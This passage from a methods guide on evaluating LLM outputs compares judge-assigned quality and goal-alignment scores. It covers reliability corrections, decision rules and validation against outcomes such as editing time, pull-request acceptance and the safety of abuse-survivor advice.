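Reliability estimated from repeated runs of the same prompt is usually too high. As Zhu notes, these runs measure only the randomness in the model's answers, so the formula counts any consistent tendency of the judge as a real property of the outputs. Varying the prompt's wording would expose tendencies that depend on that wording, though Zhu's study doesn't measure how large the effect is.

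The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which is doubtful when one judge gives both. *The Noise Is the Signal (2026)*, a paper on choosing proxy metrics for experiments, describes how an observed correlation rises when two metrics share errors as well as when they are truly aligned. Halo would raise the observed correlation between quality and goal alignment in this way. If the errors in our example correlate at 0.5, they account for 0.5 × √(0.20 × 0.15), or 0.087, of the observed 0.70. The correlation between the underlying properties is then (0.70 − 0.087) ÷ 0.825, or 0.74 rather than 0.85.

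Using two judges from different companies reduces this problem. Both judges score the same outputs for quality and goal alignment. The correlation between their scores on each measure estimates that measure's reliability. The evaluator then correlates one judge's quality scores with the other's goal scores and uses the two reliabilities to correct the result. Errors that both judges share will still distort it.

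### Four kinds of divergence

A low correlation doesn't tell a developer what is wrong, and neither does a gap. It helps to sort differences between the scores by their effect on the choice:

| Divergence | Output A (quality, goal) | Output B (quality, goal) | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different order | 5, 3 | 4, 5 | Quality favours A and goal alignment favours B |
| Same order, different gaps | 4, 2 | 5, 5 | Both favour B, but by different amounts |
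| Different averages only | 4, 3 | 5, 4 | None |
| Ceiling | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | Unknown, because the scale can't separate them |

Of these cases, only the one where the two scores rank a pair of outputs differently forces a choice between the scores for that pair. Someone who knows the purpose should read both outputs, starting with the needs that the judge marked as unmet in A. Average scores can also produce different rankings, as they did for Peng's simple and specified prompts in Chinese.

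When the order is the same but the gaps differ, as in the penalty-decision case, B wins either way. The gaps still matter if B costs more to produce, since a developer might not pay extra for one point of quality but would for three points of goal alignment. They can also change the result over several tasks. In this invented example, the two scores agree on the better prompt for each task but disagree on the better prompt overall:

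| Task | Prompt A, quality | Prompt B, quality | Prompt A, goal | Prompt B, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Viola gives a similar case, where an evaluator ranks three candidates correctly on every task and still picks the worst one overall. If the developer can use a different prompt for each kind of task, the conflict disappears. Otherwise they should check the scores on the tasks with the biggest gaps, here B's 1 for goal alignment and A's 1 for quality.

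If the goal alignment score is one point below the quality score for every output, both scores lead to the same choices, and the judge may just be stricter under the goal prompt. To check this, the evaluator can include some outputs that the user has confirmed meet every need. If even those average 4 for goal alignment, a 4 doesn't indicate a problem, and a pass mark suited to the quality score would be too high for the goal score.

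A ceiling can create false agreement between the two scores, as in the table, where B might serve the user much better than A without either score showing it. It can also create false disagreement. If two outputs both score 5 for quality but score 3 and 5 for goal alignment, they seem to differ only in goal alignment, but a quality scale with more room at the top might have put the second output ahead on quality too.

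The frequency of ties shows how much a ceiling hides differences between outputs. From the distributions of Peng's scores for simple prompts in Chinese, we can calculate that two randomly chosen outputs had the same overall quality score 82% of the time and the same goal score 42% of the time. Any correlation between such scores depends on the few outputs below the ceiling, so an evaluator should also report the share of outputs at the top of each scale.

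### Rules for using both scores

A developer who has to pick one output or one model needs a rule for turning two scores into a decision. The table applies four rules to three invented outputs:

| Rule | Polished but off target (quality 5, goal 3) | Plain but on target (quality 3, goal 4) | Good at both (quality 4, goal 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Minimum | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Goal of at least 4, then highest quality | Rejected | Second | First |
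| Report both | 5 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

The polished output and the one that is good at both have the same average. Without that third output, the polished one would win under the average, the plain one would win under the threshold, and the two would tie under the minimum.

Averaging suits decisions where strength on one score makes up for weakness on the other. An editor choosing a draft to rework may not care whether the structure or the prose needs the work. Averaging also works well for best-of-N selection. With ten outputs, a correlation of r = 0.5 between the scores, and both scores rescaled to the same spread, the output with the highest average is expected to be 1.33 standard deviations above the mean on each score. Choosing by quality alone gives 1.54 on quality and 0.77 on goal alignment, so averaging lowers expected quality by 0.21 and raises expected goal alignment by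 0.56.

The rescaling matters because the score with the larger spread has more influence on an average. In Peng's outputs from simple prompts, the goal scores had nearly three times the spread of the quality scores, so a plain average would have given goal alignment far more weight by accident.

The minimum of the two scores suits outputs that go straight to a reader and are unusable if either score is low, such as an automatic reply to a customer. Using it means treating a 3 as equally bad on both scales. If the judge is stricter under the goal prompt, the minimum will nearly always be the goal score. Noise also lowers the minimum. If both scores should be 4 and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the minimum averages about 3.7.

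A goal threshold makes sense when an output that fails its purpose has no value, however well written it is. The school's partners can't decide about the €40,000 without knowing how many students they need, so an output without that number shouldn't be chosen for its style. On the rubric given earlier, a goal score of 4 means the output meets every essential need, so 4 is a natural threshold. If no output reaches it, the developer should revise the prompt or ask the user a question rather than lower the threshold.

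Errors near the threshold matter more than errors elsewhere. Zhu's judge rejected only 0.1% of the items that were present in an answer but accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. At that error rate, an output that misses one essential need would pass about one time in ten. A person should therefore check the quotations for the essential needs in the winning output, which is quick because there is only one winner.

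Reporting the scores separately suits debugging and comparisons that other people will use for their own decisions. A developer who sees 5 for quality and 3 for goal alignment knows to work on meeting the goal, and one who sees 3 for quality and 4 for goal alignment knows to work on the writing. Viola recommends publishing the full tables of scores for each candidate and task, so that readers can apply any of these rules themselves. If evaluators have to name a winner, they should choose the rule, the weights and any threshold before seeing the scores. Otherwise, someone who preferred the polished output in the table above could pick the average afterwards and call it a draw.

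## Testing the goal score against users and results

These rules all assume that an output with a higher goal score will help its user more. The judge predicts this from the text alone, so an evaluator has to compare the score with what happened when people used the output. The evaluator must choose an outcome measure for this comparison, and that choice can decide which score looks better.

### What each outcome measures

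Four outcomes are practical for most written work:

| Outcome | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up prompts | Requests the user makes before the output is usable | Users who give up, and faults they don't notice |
| Editing time | Work the user still has to do by hand | Faults the editor doesn't notice, and differences between fast and slow editors |
| Acceptance | Whether the person responsible takes the work | Repairs made before acceptance, and failures after it |
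| Success at the later task | Whether the user achieves their purpose | How much the output contributed, since other things also affect success |

Follow-up prompts are the easiest to count, but the counts should come from real users' logs, which Peng's annotations did not. A low count is also ambiguous. If the language school's owner sends one prompt and stops, the output may have answered the question, or the owner may have hired a consultant instead, so the evaluator should ask why each user stopped.

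Editing time is a closer measure of the work a poor output creates. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked 100 finance and business professionals to rate three versions of business briefs from 1 to 10. Participants also said whether their favourite needed no, minor, moderate or significant further changes, but the study didn't time any editing. The rank correlation between quality and remaining work was −0.33, so the ranking by quality accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the ranking by remaining work. The real relationship is probably stronger, because participants reported the remaining work only for the version they liked best.

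Software projects keep the best records of acceptance. A programmer or AI agent proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer merges or rejects it. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how much work people put into reviewing and revising the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that maintainers merged most pull requests from the coding agent Claude Code, but nearly half only after human revision. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), nearly a third of merged pull requests from agents still needed bug fixes, style changes or restructuring. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

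Acceptance also depends on more than the work itself. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's history with the project and connections to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which reports a manual review of 717 pull requests, adds that some rejections may reflect a project's workflow rather than a fault in the code. An evaluator who uses acceptance as the outcome should at least hide who or what wrote each output.

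### Code that passes its tests

Passing tests is like scoring well on constraint adherence, since the code does what someone explicitly required. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, checked whether maintainers would accept such code. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

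The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, test pass rates were 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates.

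Some rejected patches had only stylistic faults, but others broke existing code or failed to solve the issue. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had similarly found, on 18 tasks, that working code often needed more tests, better formatting or general clean-up before anyone could use it.

The agents in the 2026 study had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The 68% is based on 47 patches, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points. METR's confidence intervals don't include this error.

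Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests in a pull request may check for one particular solution and so fail other valid ones. This was rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 issues had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

The human-written patches show how noisy acceptance can be. The maintainers rejected about a third of them, yet estimated that the average one was about 90% of the way to being acceptable. An evaluator should collect an estimate like this along with the decision, because a rejection alone doesn't distinguish a nearly finished output from a useless one.

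### Lesson activities and hardware answers

A rubric can miss things that users readily mention when asked for comments. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, compared three systems that used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write maths and science activities for secondary schools. One used a single short prompt, another used a chain of specialised agents, and the third had three agents discuss and revise their drafts. Twenty teachers scored activities from all three systems on a rubric worth up to 11 points, and an LLM judge used the same rubric.

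| System | Teachers' average | LLM judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 9.55 | 10.2 |
| Chain of agents | 9.05 | 10.1 |
| Discussion between agents | 10.05 | 10.6 |

The differences between the teachers' totals could be due to chance (p = 0.083), and the teachers agreed with one another no more than if they had scored at random. The rubric's first criterion, whether an activity helps learners reach the stated objectives, is close to goal alignment. The judge gave full marks on it to all 120 activities it scored, including those from three other Gemini models, so these scores can't predict any outcome.

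The teachers' comments were more informative. They wrote that student handouts from the single prompt "would need a lot of editing", and one teacher called the discussion system's worksheet and exit ticket "super helpful". Teachers evidently wanted to save preparation time, which the rubric didn't cover. With a goal card that listed "ready to print without editing" as a need, the judge could have checked for that.

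Wang and colleagues conclude that teachers strongly preferred the discussion system, but the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers who designed the systems also interpreted the teachers' comments, and they don't report how many teachers made each point. They say teachers often saw the chain of agents as better than the single prompt, although the teachers gave the chain the lowest scores. Nobody tried the activities in a classroom. The discussion system also used about 21 times as many tokens as the single prompt, so a school would need to know how much editing it saved.

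Also, the more readable of two answers may not be the more useful. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design digital circuits. For 363 questions from Stack Overflow, 19 engineers compared an LLM's answer with the human answer the questioner had accepted.

| Engineers' judgment | LLM answer | Accepted human answer |
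|---|---|---|
| Easier to read | 58.3% | 35.1% |
| Redundant, such as several alternative solutions | 65.7% | 4.4% |
| Padded with unnecessary background or summaries | 69.1% | 5.8% |

Only 50.7% of the LLM answers fully covered the main content of the accepted answer. The LLM answers might still score well on a measure of overall quality that includes clear presentation, even if an engineer then has to work out which of several fixes to try.

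The engineers could see which answer came from an LLM, which may have influenced their ratings. The study also didn't measure whether anyone solved the problem faster with either answer. Ziteng Hu and colleagues later built a system that offers fewer solutions, and an LLM judge's average score for the main content rose from 3.71 to 4.67 out of 5. But alternatives may be useful to someone whose first fix fails, so the time engineers take to get a working circuit would be a better test of whether the shorter answers help.

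### Satisfaction and benefit

Users can be satisfied with an output that doesn't help them, especially when they can't see its flaws. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examines advice for people whose partners use technology to monitor or harass them. Two researchers rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety. The answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. In a separate survey, 114 survivors reported how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult that would be.

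The researchers rated 74% of Aimee's answers as unsafe, the highest share of the four. The recurring safety problems were missing warnings, such as a warning that cutting off an abuser's access could lead to escalation. Yet survivors gave Aimee the highest average confidence, 2.35 out of 3, and the lowest difficulty. Its lead over GPT-4o and Claude could be chance, but if confidence reliably indicated safety, GPT-4o should have scored higher than Aimee on confidence, because it had the lowest share of unsafe answers (54%).

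The researchers rated 22 answers as perfect on all three criteria, and survivors did not find these significantly more actionable than the rest. With so few perfect answers, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Survivors also disagreed a lot about the same answers, partly because their circumstances differed.

Experts and users notice different problems. Prakash and colleagues found 21 answers that wrongly recommended a VPN, a tool that hides a user's internet address, for problems such as spyware. A VPN doesn't stop spyware that is already on a phone, but a frightened reader may not know that. One survivor said that getting a separate phone plan would be hard because their spouse paid the bills. A goal card for such a question should include both the safety requirements experts know about and the obstacles users face.

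Testing the judge against user satisfaction can make a correct goal score look wrong. Suppose the judge lowers an answer's goal score for omitting a vital warning, but users don't notice the omission and remain satisfied. The judge will then look inaccurate. Letting people try unsafe advice to see the results would put them at risk, so the evaluator has to use expert review instead. For safer tasks, the evaluator can ask users straight away whether they are satisfied and check later whether the output helped.

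### Where judges and experts agreed

LLM judges sometimes match expert opinion. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare reports from an automated research system. The researchers also recruited 50 people with relevant degrees or expertise and had five of them judge each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Random guessing would match at least eight about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging, but ten pairs are too few to establish how reliable the judge is.

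In other cases, the judge agrees with people only well enough to rule out poor options. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models explain in one sentence what a speaker in an interview was trying to say. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 3,560 explanations and trained people rated 60. Both ranked the same two models lowest, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to spot. The judge and the human raters disagreed about which of the other three was best.

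People and the judge also differed on individual explanations. In one case, the speaker said "oh my god, that's a lot", and the model inferred astonishment. People gave the explanation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added something the speaker hadn't stated. The task was to infer what the speaker meant, so the judge penalised the explanation for including the kind of inference the task required.

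Some goals take expertise to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before finalising their scores, and the benchmark includes only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

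With 92 pairs, Fable 5's 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than chance. Baig and colleagues also measured researchers' preferences, not the results of the research. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the human labellers had only about ten minutes per proposal.

Expert preference is therefore also a prediction of usefulness, and it can be a poor one, as the outside annotators' ratings of search sessions showed. An evaluator who has to rely on experts should check some of their ratings against results.

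### Whether better judgments lead to better results

A more accurate judge doesn't always lead to better outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used LLM judges to train small models on medical and scientific questions. Each model wrote eight answers to each question, the judge checked them against a list of criteria, and training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one experiment, the judge scored answers on each criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10.

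| Judge | Accuracy with 0–10 ratings, compared with true-or-false verdicts | Tests in which ratings trained the better model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in all four settings | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in three of four settings | 3 of 8 |

With GPT-OSS-20B, training with ratings usually produced the better model, even though ratings were the less accurate format. This is probably because ratings led to fewer ties, and in this kind of training a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all have the same score. The gains were small, averaging about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

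In another experiment, lower judging accuracy came with worse training results. Checking all the criteria in one call made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings, and training with those judgments produced the better model in only six of 16 tests.

A better result in this study means a higher score from another LLM, GPT-OSS-120B, using similar rubrics. The same model was one of three used to determine which judgments counted as accurate. When judges picked the best of several answers, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose by an average of 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 with forty. The chosen answers met more of the criteria by that model's scoring, but this doesn't show that they helped a patient or a scientist.

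The study suggests that evaluators should test a judge on the decision it will support. Accurate verdicts on the essential needs matter most when the goal score is used to decide whether an output is good enough to send. But a checklist with accurate verdicts may still leave too many ties when the score is used to pick one draft from forty.

The most direct test is an experiment with users. For each task, the evaluator generates several outputs and finds the one with the highest overall quality score and the one with the highest goal score. When these differ, each user receives one of the two at random. If users who receive the output with the higher goal score finish sooner or succeed more often, the goal score improves the choice of output. The evaluator can leave out tasks where the same output has the highest score on both, since they provide no comparison.

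### How much the goal score adds

An evaluator can run a less demanding test on outputs that people have already used. It measures how much adding the goal score to the overall quality score improves predictions of the outcome. The usual measure is explained variance (R²), which for a single score is the square of its correlation with the outcome.

Suppose quality correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, goal alignment correlates at 0.6 with it, and the two scores correlate at 0.7 with each other. With all three measures rescaled to a spread of 1, the calculation is:

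1. Quality alone explains 0.5², or 25%, of the variation in the outcome.
2. Quality predicts part of the goal score, equal to 0.7 × quality. Subtracting that part leaves a remainder with a variance of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.
3. The remainder's covariance with the outcome, which measures how far they vary together, is 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25.
4. The remainder's correlation with the outcome is therefore 0.25 ÷ √0.51 = 0.35. Its square adds about 12 percentage points, for a total of 37%.

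The same calculation gives these results for other correlations:

| Quality and outcome | Goal and outcome | Quality and goal | Explained by quality | Explained by goal | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 25% | 36% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 25% | 9% | 25% |

In the first row, adding the goal score to the quality score improves the prediction a lot, but adding the quality score to the goal score improves it by only about one point. An evaluator who only wants to predict this outcome could drop the quality score. In the third row, both scores are worth keeping because each contains predictive information that the other lacks. The last row shows that a goal score can correlate with the outcome without improving the prediction, because the quality score already contains all of its useful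 information.

The gain of about one point in the second row may come from having a second score rather than from measuring the goal, because averaging two noisy measurements of the same property also improves prediction. If two runs of the quality prompt correlated at 0.9 with each other and at 0.5 with the outcome, using both would raise explained variance from 25% to the same 26%. In the first row, if two quality runs correlated at 0.8, using both would raise explained variance from 25% to 28%, so about three of the 12 points could have come from any second judgment. A fair test therefore compares one quality score plus one goal score with two quality scores, and also gives the quality judge the goal card.

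Small samples exaggerate the gain. Adding any second score raises explained variance at least slightly in the data used to estimate the weights. With 30 outputs, a column of random numbers would raise it from 25% to nearly 28% on average. The evaluator should estimate the weights on some tasks and measure the gain on others.

The evaluator needs about 45 independent outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain in the first row at the usual 5% significance level, and about 440 for the gain in the second row. The second gain is too small to justify adding another score, even if it is real.

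A noisy outcome also makes the gain look smaller. If only 70% of the variation in editing time reflects differences between outputs, and the rest comes from who edited them, the first row's figures fall from 25% and 37% to about 18% and 26%. Having two people edit each output reduces this noise. If several outputs come from the same task, the evaluator should first subtract the task's average from each score and outcome, because differences between tasks can inflate the correlations.

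### Choosing the outcome beforehand

The evaluator should choose the main outcome before seeing any results, because different outcomes can favour different scores. These invented correlations, all scaled so that higher is better, could come from one trial of reports for small businesses:

| Outcome | Correlation with quality | Correlation with goal alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after reading | 0.6 | 0.4 |
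| Less editing time | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The owner could make the decision | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Someone who wanted to save the cost of a goal score could report only satisfaction, and someone selling a goal-scoring tool could report only the last row. Chance can also produce a favorable result. If a goal score adds no value and an evaluator tests it on four independent outcomes at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

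The main outcome should come from the purpose on the goal card. For the language school, it could be whether the partners were able to decide about the €40,000 at their next meeting without commissioning more research. It matters more to the school whether the online courses eventually made money, but that would take a year or more to find out and would also depend on the teachers, the advertising and the local competition.

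The plan should also state when to measure the outcome and what to do about missing data. If an owner abandons the report after ten minutes, the log will show little editing and no follow-up prompts. Unless the plan counts an abandoned report as a failure, the least useful report in the trial could get the best result.
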